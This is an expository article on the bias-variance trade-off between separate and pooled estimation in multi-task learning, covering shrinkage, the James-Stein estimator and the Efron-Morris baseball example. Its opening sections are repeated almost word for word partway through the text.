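# Separate versus pooled estimation in multi-task learning: the bias-variance trade-off

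## Separate and pooled estimators and the errors they make

Multi-task learning solves several related problems together, so that data from one can improve the solution of another. For example, a group of hospitals may each want to predict how well the same procedure will work on their own patients, or a mail provider may want a spam filter for every user. Each problem often has little data. The learner can either fit a separate model to each problem's data or fit one pooled model to all the data and use it for every problem. A separate model fitted to little data also fits the random variation in that data, and statisticians call the resulting error variance. A pooled model is more stable because it uses more data, but it may not fit any problem exactly, and the resulting error is called bias.

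A chain of shops faces this choice whenever it estimates demand. *Borrowing Strength Across Stores* (Bekci, Jasin and Uichanco, 2026) studies a European clothing retailer with several hundred shops. For each shop, the retailer wants a demand model, which turns the features of the garments on offer (price, style and so on) into the probability that a customer picks each one. The chain sold about 780,000 dresses in 53 weeks, but in a given week an average shop stocked 39 different dresses and sold 25 in all, which is little data for estimating its customers' tastes. Pooling the shops' data gives a much larger sample, but a single model for the chain can't account for how tastes vary with climate, demographics and local competition.

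### Tasks, loss and the two fits

A task is one learning problem with its own data distribution and its own best solution. In the example, each shop is a task. There are m tasks with n examples each, so N = mn examples in total. A model is a choice of parameters θ from some class, and the loss measures how badly θ fits one example. For predicting a quantity, the usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. For the shops, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the customer's actual choice.

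What the learner would like to minimise is the expected loss on task j, the average over every example the task could produce. The θ that does so is the task's best solution. The learner cannot compute an expected loss without knowing the distribution, so it uses the average loss over the training examples as a stand-in and picks the θ with the lowest value. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It comes in two versions here:

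- Separate ERM minimises, for each task, the average loss over that task's n examples. The result is m models.
- Pooled ERM minimises the average loss over all N examples. The result is one model, which every task uses.

Duan and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, write separate and pooled estimation as the same problem of choosing m parameter vectors to minimise the summed training loss, subject to a constraint on which combinations are allowed. Without a constraint, the problem splits into m separate fits. Requiring all m vectors to be equal gives the pooled fit. Looser constraints give partial pooling, which the next section introduces with baseball averages. Because the pooled model solves the same problem as the separate models with an added constraint, its training loss can never be lower than theirs, so any advantage it has must appear on new data.

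When tasks differ in size, the pooled model depends on how their losses are weighted. Bekci and colleagues sum the losses of all customers, so a shop with more customers has more influence on the pooled model. Agorio, Cerviño and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Learning from Scarce Data via Multi-Task Constrained Optimization*, average within each task first, which gives every task equal weight. The two methods are equivalent when every task has n examples.

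Both separate and pooled fits are judged by their excess risk on a task, which is the model's expected loss on that task minus the lowest expected loss that any model in the class attains. Bekci and colleagues split the distance between the pooled model and a shop's true parameters into an estimation error, which causes variance and shrinks as the sample grows, and a fixed mismatch between the pooled target and the shop, which causes bias. Heterogeneity is how far apart the tasks' best solutions are.

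### The two errors for averages

The errors of separate and pooled estimators can be calculated exactly when each task is to estimate an average. *Multi-Task Averaging* (Feldman, Gupta and Frigyik, 2011) treats the estimation of several averages as multi-task regression in which each task's model is a constant, and applies it to expected sales and final class grades. Suppose task j has a true average μⱼ, and each of its n observations equals μⱼ plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared loss of an estimate θ on a new observation is σ² + (θ − μⱼ)². The lowest possible expected loss is σ², so the excess risk is (θ − μⱼ)².

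ERM with squared loss returns the sample mean. The separate estimate for task j is therefore the mean of that task's n observations, and the pooled estimate is the mean of all N observations.

To find the expected error of any estimate t, add and subtract its expected value E[t] inside the square. The cross term vanishes, because t − E[t] is zero on average, and what remains is

E(t − μⱼ)² = E(t − E[t])² + (E[t] − μⱼ)²

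that is, variance plus squared bias. Hoff, in *Estimation of group effects*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, goes through the same steps.

The separate estimate has expected value μⱼ, so its bias is zero. Its variance is that of a mean of n independent observations, s = σ²/n. Since there is no bias, the separate error is s for every task.

The pooled estimate is the mean of the m separate ones. Their noise is independent, so the variance of the mean is m · s/m² = s/m. Its expected value, though, is the centre of the true averages, μ̄ = (μ₁ + … + μₘ)/m, and this differs from μⱼ unless task j happens to sit there. The pooled error for task j is

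s/m + (μⱼ − μ̄)²

and its average over the m tasks is s/m + V, where V is the mean squared distance of the true averages from their centre. V is the measure of heterogeneity for this section. Duan and Wang use a stricter one, a distance δ that no task's true average may exceed from a common point, and arrive at a pooled error of the same shape, 1/(mn) + δ² for noise variance 1.

Pooling has the lower average error exactly when s/m + V < s, or

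V < s(1 − 1/m).

The right-hand side is the variance that pooling removes, and the left-hand side is the squared bias that it brings in.

With ten tasks, noise variance 1 and n = 25 observations per task, s is 0.04 and the break-even V is 0.036. Separate estimates are better once the true averages typically lie more than 0.19 from their centre, about a fifth of the standard deviation of a single observation. With n = 100, the break-even V drops to 0.009, a typical distance of 0.095. In the table, the true averages stay fixed with V = 0.02 while n increases.

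| Observations per task (n) | Separate error | Pooled error | Break-even V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| 45 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

The tasks are the same in every row. Pooling has a lower error than separate estimation at 25 observations, the same error at 45 and eight times the error at 400, because the separate error goes to zero as the data grows while the pooled error levels off at V. Whether a set of tasks is similar enough to pool therefore depends on how much data each task has.

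Going from 10 tasks to 1,000 at n = 100 raises the break-even V only slightly, from 0.009 to 0.00999, because the pooled estimate's variance is already small with ten tasks and adding more does not reduce its bias.

The number of tasks can drop out of the condition for pooling to have the lower expected error. In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) suppose that each participant's true average is a random draw from a population with variance τ². The expected V among m draws is then τ²(1 − 1/m), the factor (1 − 1/m) cancels from both sides of the condition, and pooling has the lower expected error when n < σ²/τ². Their example has noise variance 10, τ² = 1 and three participants. With 5 observations each, a participant has an expected error of 2 alone and 1.3 in the pool. With 25 each, it is 0.4 alone and 0.8 in the pool. With exactly 10 each, the expected error is the same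 however the participants are grouped.

### When a task is more than one average

If each task's target is a list of d numbers instead of one, both variances and the break-even V grow d-fold. Agorio and colleagues give an example with d = 2 and four tasks, whose true averages lie at distance a from the origin, one in each direction along the two axes. With noise variance σ² in each coordinate of a task's estimate, the separate error is 2σ² and the pooled error is σ²/2 + a². In their simulations, which kept the true averages fixed, separate estimation had the lower error at σ = 1 and pooled estimation did at σ = 2.

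Separate fitting has an even larger error in regression than in estimating averages. For a linear model with D coefficients, inputs from a normal distribution with mean zero, and more than D + 1 examples, Donahue and Kleinberg derive an error of σ²D/(n − D − 1) for separate fitting. With ten coefficients, noise variance σ² = 1 and n = 25 examples, the error is 0.71, compared with 0.04 for a single average from the same amount of data. When n is much larger than D, the formula is close to σ²D/n, and separate and pooled fits compare as they do for averages.

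For the shops' demand model, the split into variance and squared bias is only approximate because the loss is not quadratic. For most richer models, theory provides generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on the expected loss rather than exact values. The same pattern still appeared when Bekci and colleagues simulated ten shops and measured the revenue lost by choosing products and prices from the estimated model. With 50 customers per shop, the pooled model lost less revenue than the separate models when the shops were alike and more when they differed strongly. When the differences were held fixed and the number of customers rose from 30 to 500, the separate models' loss fell sharply while the pooled model's stayed nearly flat.

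The results on real sales data are less tidy. Each model ranked a shop's garments by predicted revenue and was scored on the share of actual revenue that the top fifth brought in. Separate models captured 34.13% and the pooled model 33.67%, while a partially pooled estimate beat both. Compared with separate models, the pooled model did worst where sales were thinnest, which is where one would expect it to do best. In the third of shop-weeks with the lowest recent sales, it captured 38.55%, against 40.79% for separate models. It came out ahead only in the middle third, by 31.62% to 30.51%. Bekci and colleagues' explanation is that shop-weeks with few sales often have fewer garments to rank, so less data is needed to rank them. This seems plausible, and it fits the formulas, in which n matters only in relation to the noise and the number of things to estimate.

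## Separate and pooled estimators and the errors they make

Multi-task learning is machine learning that handles several related problems together, so that data from one can improve the solution of another. For example, a group of hospitals may each want to predict how well the same procedure will work on their own patients, or a mail provider may want a spam filter for every user. Often no single problem has much data. Two simple options are to fit a separate model to each problem's data or to pool all the data and fit one model for every problem. A separate model fitted to little data also fits the random quirks of that data, and the resulting error is called variance. A pooled model is less sensitive to these quirks, but it is a compromise that may not suit any problem exactly, and the error from that compromise is called bias.

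A chain of shops faces this choice whenever it estimates demand. Bekci, Jasin and Uichanco (2026), in *Borrowing Strength Across Stores*, studied a European clothing retailer with several hundred shops. For each shop, the retailer wants a demand model that uses the features of the garments on offer, such as price and style, to predict the probability that a customer picks each one. The chain sold about 780,000 dresses in 53 weeks, but in a given week an average shop stocked 39 different dresses and sold 25 in all, which is little data for estimating the tastes of one shop's customers. Pooling the shops' data provides many more sales to estimate from, but tastes vary with climate, demographics and local competition, and a single model for the chain ignores that variation.

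### Tasks, loss and the two fits

A task is one learning problem with its own data distribution and its own best solution, such as each shop in the example. There are m tasks with n examples each, for a total of N = mn examples. A model is a choice of parameters θ from some class, and the loss measures how badly θ fits one example. The usual loss for predicting a quantity is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. For the shops, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the customer's actual choice.

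What the learner would like to minimise is the expected loss on task j, the average over every example the task could produce. The θ that does so is the task's best solution. The learner cannot compute an expected loss without knowing the distribution, so it uses the average loss over the training examples as a stand-in and picks the θ with the lowest value. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It comes in two versions here:

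- Separate ERM minimises, for each task, the average loss over that task's n examples. The result is m models.
- Pooled ERM minimises the average loss over all N examples. The result is one model, which every task uses.

Duan and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, write separate and pooled estimation as a single problem of choosing m parameter vectors to minimise the summed training loss, subject to a constraint on which combinations are allowed. With no constraint, the problem splits into m separate fits. Requiring all m vectors to be equal gives the pooled fit. Looser constraints give partial pooling, which the next section introduces with baseball averages. Because the pooled fit solves the same problem as the separate fits with an added constraint, its summed training loss can never be lower than theirs, so any advantage it has must show on new data.

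When tasks have different numbers of examples, the pooled model depends on how their losses are combined. Bekci and colleagues sum the losses over all customers, so a shop with more customers has more influence on the pooled model. Agorio, Cerviño and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Learning from Scarce Data via Multi-Task Constrained Optimization*, average the losses within each task first, so every task has equal weight. The two methods are equivalent when every task has n examples.

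Excess risk measures how well either fit does on a task. It is the fit's expected loss on that task minus the lowest expected loss that any model in the class attains. Bekci and colleagues split the pooled model's distance from a shop's true parameters into an estimation error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and a mismatch between the pooled target and the shop, which stays fixed. Variance comes from the estimation error and bias from the mismatch. The tasks' heterogeneity is how far apart their best solutions are.

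### The two errors for averages

*Multi-Task Averaging* (Feldman, Gupta and Frigyik, 2011) treats the estimation of several averages as multi-task regression in which each task's model is a constant, and applies it to expected sales and final class grades. In this setting, the excess risk can be calculated exactly. Suppose task j has a true average μⱼ, and each of its n observations equals μⱼ plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². Predicting θ for a new observation from task j gives an expected squared loss of σ² + (θ − μⱼ)². The lowest possible expected loss is σ², so the excess risk is (θ − μⱼ)², the squared distance between the estimate and the true average.

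ERM with squared loss returns the sample mean. The separate estimate for task j is therefore the mean of that task's n observations, and the pooled estimate is the mean of all N observations.

To find the expected error of any estimate t, add and subtract its expected value E[t] inside the square. The cross term vanishes, because t − E[t] is zero on average, and what remains is

E(t − μⱼ)² = E(t − E[t])² + (E[t] − μⱼ)²

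that is, variance plus squared bias. Hoff, in *Estimation of group effects*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, goes through the same steps.

The separate estimate has expected value μⱼ, so it is unbiased. Its variance is s = σ²/n, because it is the mean of n independent observations. Its expected squared error is therefore also s, for every task.

The pooled estimate is the mean of the m separate ones. Their noise is independent, so the variance of the mean is m · s/m² = s/m. Its expected value, though, is the centre of the true averages, μ̄ = (μ₁ + … + μₘ)/m, and this differs from μⱼ unless task j happens to sit there. The pooled error for task j is

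s/m + (μⱼ − μ̄)²

and its average over the m tasks is s/m + V, where V is the mean squared distance of the true averages from their centre. V is the measure of heterogeneity for this section. Duan and Wang use a stricter one, a distance δ from a common point that no task's true average may exceed, and arrive at a pooled error of the same shape, 1/(mn) + δ² for noise variance 1.

Pooling has the lower average error exactly when s/m + V < s, or

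V < s(1 − 1/m).

The right-hand side is the variance that pooling removes, and the left-hand side is the squared bias that it brings in.

With ten tasks, noise variance 1 and n = 25 observations per task, s is 0.04 and the break-even V is 0.036. Separate estimates become the better choice once the true averages typically lie more than 0.19 from their centre, about a fifth of the standard deviation of a single observation. With n = 100, the break-even V drops to 0.009, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.095. The table keeps the true averages fixed at V = 0.02 and increases n.

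| Observations per task (n) | Separate error | Pooled error | Break-even V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| 45 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

The tasks are the same in every row. Pooling has the lower error at 25 observations per task, the two estimators have equal error at 45, and the pooled error is eight times as large at 400. This is because, as the number of observations grows, the separate error goes to zero while the pooled error approaches V. Whether a set of tasks is similar enough to pool therefore depends on how much data each task has.

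Adding tasks beyond ten helps pooling only a little. At n = 100, going from 10 tasks to 1,000 raises the break-even V from 0.009 to 0.00999, because the pooled estimate's variance is already small with ten tasks and more tasks don't remove its bias.

The number of tasks can drop out of the condition. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, suppose that each participant's true average is a random draw from a population with variance τ². Among m draws the expected V is τ²(1 − 1/m). The factor (1 − 1/m) then appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, so pooling has the lower expected error when n < σ²/τ². In their example, the noise variance is 10, τ² = 1 and there are three participants. With 5 observations each, a participant has an expected error of 2 alone and 1.3 in the pool. With 25 each, it is 0.4 alone and 0.8 in the pool. With exactly 10 each, the expected error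 is the same however the participants are grouped.

### When a task is more than one average

If each task's target is a list of d numbers instead of one, both variances grow d-fold, and so does the break-even V. Agorio and colleagues give an example with d = 2 and four tasks, whose true averages lie at distance a from the origin, one in each direction along the two axes. If each coordinate of a task's estimate has noise variance σ², the separate error is 2σ² and the pooled error is σ²/2 + a². In their simulations, the separate estimates had the lower error at σ = 1 and the pooled estimate did at σ = 2.

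Separate fitting has a larger error in regression than in estimating an average. For a linear model with D coefficients, inputs from a normal distribution with mean zero, and more than D + 1 examples, Donahue and Kleinberg derive an error of σ²D/(n − D − 1) for the separate fit. With ten coefficients, noise variance 1 and 25 examples, that is 0.71, against 0.04 for a single average estimated from the same number of examples. When n is much larger than D, the error is close to σ²D/n, and the comparison with the pooled fit works the same way as for averages.

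The loss of the shops' demand model is not quadratic, so it splits only approximately into variance and squared bias. (For most richer models, theory offers generalisation bounds, which limit the expected loss from above but don't give its exact value.) Bekci and colleagues still found the same pattern for the shops' model when they simulated ten shops and measured the revenue lost by choosing products and prices from the estimated model. With 50 customers per shop, the pooled model lost less when the shops were alike and more when they differed strongly, and the two loss curves crossed in between. When they held the differences constant and raised the number of customers from 30 to 500, the separate models' loss fell sharply and the pooled model's stayed nearly flat.

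The results on real sales data are more mixed. The test was to rank each shop's garments by predicted revenue and measure the share of actual revenue that the top fifth brought in. Separate models captured 34.13% and the pooled model 33.67%, and a partially pooled estimate beat both. The pooled model fell furthest behind in the third of shop-weeks with the lowest recent sales, where one would expect it to do best. It captured 38.55% there, against 40.79% for separate models. It was ahead only in the middle third, by 31.62% to 30.51%. Bekci and colleagues' explanation is that shop-weeks with few sales often have fewer garments to rank, and so need less data. That is plausible, and it fits the formulas, in which n matters only relative to the noise and the number of things to estimate.

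### One task's error

The break-even condition so far concerns the average over tasks. For task j alone, pooling is better when (μⱼ − μ̄)² < s(1 − 1/m), which is the same condition with the task's own squared distance from the centre in place of V. If every task is below the threshold, pooling helps them all. If V is below it but some tasks are above it, pooling lowers the average error but raises the error on those tasks.

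Suppose nine of ten tasks have the same true average and the tenth lies 0.5 higher, again with noise variance 1 and n = 25. The centre is 0.05 above the nine and 0.45 below the tenth, so V is 0.0225, below the threshold of 0.036. Pooling therefore has the lower average error, 0.0265 compared with 0.04 for separate estimation. Error on each of the nine falls from 0.04 to 0.0065, but error on the tenth rises to 0.2065, more than five times its error under separate estimation. This harm is usually called negative transfer.

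Pooling can hurt a single task more as the number of tasks grows. For a given V, one task can lie at a squared distance of up to (m − 1)V from the centre, with the others bunched together on the opposite side. At break-even, that task's pooled error is 8.2 times its separate error when there are 10 tasks, and 98 times when there are 100. A low average error over many tasks therefore does little to limit the error on any one of them.

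With two tasks and equal noise, pooling either helps both tasks or hurts both. *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (2026) gives the exact pooled error for the first task as a variance plus a squared bias, where the bias is the gap between the two true means times the second task's weight in the pooled estimate. With equal noise, this weight is the second task's share of the data, and it follows that pooling helps the first task when the squared gap is below σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). The threshold is the same for the second task, whatever the sample sizes.

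Pooling that helps two participants can hurt one of them when a third joins. In Donahue and Kleinberg's example, a hospital with 5 observations and one with 25 both gain from merging, as the small one's expected error falls from 2 to 1.72 and the large one's from 0.4 to 0.39. If another hospital with 5 observations joins, the large one's error rises to 0.41, worse than alone. The two small hospitals each get 1.55, but they would get 1.5 by pooling only with each other, because the large one's data dominate the merged estimate. These are expected errors over random draws of the true averages, and Donahue and Kleinberg warn that a participant far from the mean may have a much larger error.

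A learner can roughly check from the data whether pooling will reduce the average error over tasks, but not whether it will reduce the error on a particular task. The observed spread of the separate estimates around the pooled one is, in expectation, V + s(1 − 1/m), where V is the spread of the true averages, s is the noise variance of each separate estimate and m is the number of tasks. Subtracting the noise part gives an estimate of V. With ten tasks this estimate is rough. Even if all the true averages agree and the noise is normal, the standard deviation of the observed spread is nearly half its expected value. With a hundred tasks that falls to about 14%. For one task there is nothing to average over. Even if its true average is exactly at the centre, noise alone puts its separate estimate at an expected squared distance of s(1 − 1/m) from the pooled one, and pooling stops helping a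 task once its true average is that far from the centre. Hoff compares each group's own average with an estimate that moves it part of the way to the centre, and concludes that the group's error may go up or down, "and you don't know which!"

His data, which illustrate the difficulty, are 919 radon measurements from 85 counties in Minnesota, on a logarithmic scale, with an estimated noise variance of 0.57 and a variance between counties of 0.088. For a typical county, the statewide average therefore has an expected squared error of about 0.09. Washington County has 46 measurements, so its own average is more accurate, with an expected squared error of about 0.012. Lac qui Parle County has only two measurements, and its own average has an expected squared error of about 0.29, so the statewide average is the better estimate if the county is typical. But its two measurements average 6.21, the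 highest of all 85 counties, compared with a statewide centre of 4.95. Either the county has a lot of radon, which pooling would hide, or the two measurements happened to come out high.

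## Estimating 18 baseball batting averages

An estimate can lie between a task's own average and the average of all tasks, which seems sensible for a county with two radon measurements. Statisticians call such an estimate shrunken because it pulls the task's own average towards a common centre. Shrinkage is a form of partial pooling, and its theory starts from a surprising result called Stein's paradox.

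Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, considered independent, normally distributed observations with the same variance, each with its own unknown mean. The usual estimate of each mean is the observation itself, which is the separate estimate here. With one or two means, no other method has a total expected squared error that is at least as low for every set of true means and lower for some. With three or more, Stein proved that another method has a lower total expected squared error whatever the true means are, even if they are far apart and unrelated.

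### The James–Stein estimator

Willard James and Stein published a simple formula in 1961. Let xⱼ be the separate estimate for task j, with variance s, and fix any point c before looking at the data. The James–Stein estimate for task j is

c + (1 − (m − 2)s/Q)(xⱼ − c), where Q = Σ(xⱼ − c)².

Pulling the observed averages towards c can help because noise tends to leave them, taken together, further from c than the true averages are. The expected value of Q is Σ(μⱼ − c)² + ms, where noise contributes the ms. The formula pulls strongly if Q is about as large as noise alone would make it, and hardly at all if Q is much larger.

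The proof that the total error falls takes only a few lines. Replace m − 2 in the formula by a constant a, to be chosen later. Squaring and summing the errors gives the total for the separate estimates, whose expected value is ms, minus 2as · Σ(xⱼ − μⱼ)(xⱼ − c)/Q, plus a²s²/Q. For normal noise, the expected value of (xⱼ − μⱼ) times a function of the data equals s times the expected slope of that function in xⱼ, a fact that now goes by the name of Stein's lemma. The slopes of (xⱼ − c)/Q add up to (m − 2)/Q, so the total expected error is

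ms − s²(2a(m − 2) − a²) · E[1/Q].

The saving is largest at a = m − 2, where it equals (m − 2)²s² · E[1/Q]. This is positive for any true averages when there are three or more tasks, and zero when there are two. The true averages affect the saving only through E[1/Q], which becomes small when they lie far from c. A badly chosen c therefore doesn't increase the expected total error, but reduces it very little.

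A learner with no good guess for c can shrink towards the grand mean x̄, which is the pooled estimate:

x̄ + (1 − (m − 3)s/Q)(xⱼ − x̄), where Q is now Σ(xⱼ − x̄)².

Estimating the centre uses one degree of freedom, so m − 2 becomes m − 3 and the method needs at least four tasks. If Q is smaller than (m − 3)s, the factor in front of (xⱼ − x̄) is negative, which moves every estimate to the other side of the centre. Setting the factor to zero in that case gives the pooled estimate and lowers the expected error further.

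### What the shrinkage factor estimates

Suppose every estimate keeps a fixed fraction w of its distance from the centre of the true averages. Its noise then has variance w²s, and its average squared bias is (1 − w)²V, where V is again the mean squared distance of the true averages from their centre. The sum w²s + (1 − w)²V is smallest at

w = V/(V + s),

and putting this value back in gives an average error of

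Vs/(V + s).

No single fraction can do better. Setting w = 1 gives the separate estimates, and setting w = 0 gives the pooled estimate.

The learner doesn't know V, but can estimate it from the spread of the separate estimates. With many tasks that spread, Q/m, is close to V + s. Then (m − 3)s/Q is close to s/(V + s), and the factor in the formula is close to V/(V + s). The learner combines the tasks because one task's average alone gives no information about V.

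Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, reach the same formula from a Bayesian starting point. Like Donahue and Kleinberg, they suppose that the true averages are random draws from a normal population with variance τ². If τ² were known, the best estimate would keep a fraction τ²/(τ² + s) of each task's distance from the population's centre. Although τ² is unknown, (m − 3)s/Q has an expected value of exactly s/(τ² + s) under this model, which explains the 3 in the formula. The method is called empirical Bayes because the prior distribution is estimated from the data of all the tasks instead of being specified in advance. Estimating the prior loses little accuracy unless there are very few tasks. When the centre is known, the James–Stein estimate achieves a share (m − 2)/m of the reduction in expected squared error that the true prior would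 give, which is a third with three tasks, 89% with 18 and 98% with 100.

### The 1970 season

Efron and Morris tried the method on 18 major league baseball players who had batted exactly 45 times early in the 1970 season. They estimated each player's batting average, the share of his official at-bats that end in a hit, for the rest of the season. The later averages, mostly from several hundred at-bats, served as the true ones. Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they wanted at least one extreme case that would be difficult for the method. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

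Over 45 at-bats, the average of a player who hits .265 in the long run has a standard deviation of about .066, so a start of .330 or .200 by luck alone is not unusual. Efron and Morris applied an arcsine transformation to all the averages, which makes the noise variance s very close to 1 for every player, and measured the errors on the transformed scale.

On that scale Q was about 19, and noise alone would have produced 17 on average. The 18 players' early averages therefore varied only slightly more than those of equally skilled players would by chance. The formula kept only 0.209 of each player's distance from the grand mean, so an early average of .378 became an estimate of .286, and one of .178 became .244.

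The total squared error was 17.56 for the separate estimates and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. Efron and Morris do not report the error of the pooled estimate, which gives every player the group's average of .265, but it is 5.66 when calculated from their table.

| Estimate for each player | Total squared error | Error per player |
|---|---|---|
| His own early average (separate) | 17.56 | 0.98 |
| Shrunken towards the grand mean | 5.01 | 0.28 |
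| The average of all 18 players (pooled) | 5.66 | 0.31 |

Shrinkage cut the error of the separate estimates by a factor of 3.5 and was more accurate than the player's own observed average for 15 of the 18 players. But giving every player the same pooled estimate would have achieved most of that gain, because the true averages had V of about 0.31, well below the break-even point for pooling.

Shrinkage's small lead over pooling is weak evidence that it is the better method. If one treats the later averages as exact, the pooled estimate had an expected total error of about 6.7. Efron and Morris's bound for the shrunken estimates is 7.1, so neither method was a clear favourite for these players before the season. The later averages are also noisy. By the same variance formula, their noise adds about 3 to each of the three totals, and removing it would leave roughly 14.6 for the separate estimates,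 2.0 for the shrunken and 2.7 for the pooled. Efron and Morris mention this noise without giving the figures, and note that allowing for it makes their method look better against the sample mean.

### At most a factor of two

The ideal error Vs/(V + s) is always below the separate error s and, with many tasks, below the pooled error V. It is at least half of the smaller error, because the smaller error divided by the ideal one equals 1 plus the ratio of the smaller to the larger, and that ratio is at most 1. The table gives errors in units of s for a large number of tasks.

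| V/s | Separate | Pooled | Ideal shrinkage | Better of the two ÷ ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.10 |
| 0.31 (the baseball players) | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 1.10 |

Shrinking gives the full factor of two only at the break-even point, V = s. Away from that point, a learner who already knows whether separate or pooled estimation is better gains little from it. For the baseball players, shrinking could have improved on pooling by at most a factor of 1.31, and the actual factor was 1.13.

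A learner who doesn't know whether separate or pooled estimation is better gains much more from shrinkage, because the wrong choice can be worse by any factor. When there are few tasks, though, shrinkage can have a larger error than pooling. If 18 players had exactly the same ability, the total expected error would be 1 for the pooled estimate, 3 for the shrunken estimates and 18 for the separate ones.

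In another of the paper's examples, separate and pooled estimation have similar errors. Efron and Morris used 500 simulations at each of 17 sample sizes to estimate how often Pearson's chi-squared test rejects a true hypothesis. The nominal rate is 5%. The separate estimates had a total error of 18.9. Using 5% for every estimate, which is nearly the same as pooling because the 17 estimates averaged 5.1%, gave an error of 23.4. Shrinking the estimates towards 5% gave an error of 10.2, so the error of the separate estimates was 1.85 times as large.

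### Tasks with unequal data

The 18 players all had 45 at-bats because the James–Stein formula assumes equal noise. When the noise differs, each task needs its own factor V/(V + sⱼ), and the estimate for a task with less data moves further towards the centre. Lac qui Parle County has two radon measurements, and its estimate keeps 24% of its distance from the statewide centre, dropping from 6.21 to about 5.25. Washington County has 46 measurements, and its estimate keeps 88%.

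Efron and Morris applied a rule of this kind to infection with the parasite that causes toxoplasmosis in 36 cities of El Salvador. The highest measured rate was 29% above what the ages of the city's inhabitants predicted, but the sample was so small that this figure had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The rule reduced the estimate from 29% to 3.5%. The second-highest city's estimate, which had a standard deviation of only 4 points, fell from 21% to 19%. Shrinkage therefore changed the order of the cities. Unlike in the baseball example, there is no later record to check the estimates against, so the gain that Efron and Morris calculate depends on their model of how the cities' true rates vary.

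### The objection from Clemente

Stein's theorem guarantees a lower total expected squared error, but not a lower error for each player. Clemente started at .400 and batted .346 for the rest of the season. His shrunken estimate was .290, slightly further from .346 than his early average was. With 18 tasks, shrinkage can raise the expected squared error on a single task to as much as 4.6 times that of its separate estimate, if the task lies far from all the others.

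Efron and Morris's remedy, the limited-translation estimator, follows the James–Stein formula but never moves an estimate more than a set distance from the task's own average. A version with a limit of 0.68 standard deviations keeps 80% of the James–Stein reduction in total expected error, and it lowers the worst expected error on any one task from 4.6 times the error of separate estimation to about 1.5 times. It estimated Clemente's average at .351, almost exactly right. A version with a looser limit, which keeps 90% of the reduction, estimated it at .334. Its total error for the 18 players was about 4.5, lower than that of James–Stein.

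Limiting how far each estimate can move toward the group mean protects players whose extreme start reflects their ability, but it hurts those who were only lucky or unlucky, and the 45 at-bats don't show which is which. Thurman Munson started at .178 and then batted .316, and every estimator that Efron and Morris tried had its largest error on him. On the transformed scale, that error was 1.08 with full shrinkage, 1.49 with the stricter limit and 2.17 with his own early average. Of the four players who started best, Clemente stayed far above the group, while the other three fell to .298, .276 and .222. His record in earlier years set Clemente apart, and a learner who has such a record would do better to use it as data than to rely on a limit.

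### The objection from unrelated quantities

A second complaint is that the theorem also applies to unrelated quantities. One could take estimates of a batting average, the weight of a chocolate bar and the wheat harvest of Kansas, divide each by the standard deviation of its noise, and shrink them towards a common point, and the total expected error would still fall. It seems absurd that data on a harvest could improve the estimate of a batting average.

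The combined method is certain to lower the sum of the expected errors, but it can raise the expected error of any one of the three quantities, including the batter's average. Few people have a use for that sum when the quantities are as unrelated as a harvest and a chocolate bar.

The reduction in error is also tiny unless the quantities lie near the chosen point. With three quantities, each one standard deviation from it, James and Stein's bound guarantees a reduction of at least 8%. At ten standard deviations each, the guarantee is about 0.1%. Unrelated quantities will usually be far apart relative to the noise, so the formula barely changes their estimates. The theorem allows any quantities to be combined, but a learner gets a worthwhile gain only from tasks whose true averages are close compared with the noise.

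### Thousands of decisions at once

Some organisations do bear the total cost of many errors, such as a retailer that sets stock levels for thousands of products. The demand for one product may have nothing to do with the demand for another. Gupta and Kallus (2019), in *Data-Pooling in Stochastic Optimization*, ask whether combining the data helps there too. Stochastic optimisation means choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost when some quantity, such as tomorrow's demand, is uncertain. The usual method, sample average approximation (SAA), picks the decision that would have cost least on the observed data, which is separate ERM with the cost as the loss.

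Gupta and Kallus use the newsvendor problem as their running example. A seller orders stock before knowing the demand, and if a missed sale costs nine times as much as an unsold item, the best order is the 90th percentile of demand. They simulated 10,000 such problems with 20 observations each. Their method, Shrunken-SAA, removed over 80% of SAA's extra loss relative to a seller who knew every demand distribution.

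Shrunken-SAA adds α artificial observations to each task's data, with the same α for every task. They come from an anchor, a distribution common to all tasks, which can be a fixed guess or the average of the tasks' observed distributions. For a task with n observations of its own, the anchor has weight α/(n + α). With α = 0, the method is SAA. As α grows, the anchor's weight approaches 1, and if the anchor is the averaged distribution, the method approaches pooled estimation.

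The method chooses α by leave-one-out validation. For each candidate α, it removes one observation, solves that task with the remaining data and the anchor, and records the decision's loss on the removed observation. It repeats this for every observation of every task and keeps the α with the lowest total loss. Pooling the validation losses of thousands of tasks gives enough data to choose α, which no single task could provide. Gupta and Kallus prove that the method's average loss exceeds that of the best possible α by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of tasks, even if each task's data stay few. The proof covers strongly convex losses and decisions from a finite set, and it treats the amount of data per task as random.

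When the task is to estimate an average under squared error, the ideal α for this procedure is σ²/V, with V measured from the anchor's average. The anchor's weight is then s/(V + s), the same as in ideal Stein shrinkage. Gupta and Kallus show that an α estimated from the data attains the ideal saving as the number of tasks grows. Unlike the James–Stein theorem, their result doesn't require normal noise, but it holds only in the limit of many tasks.

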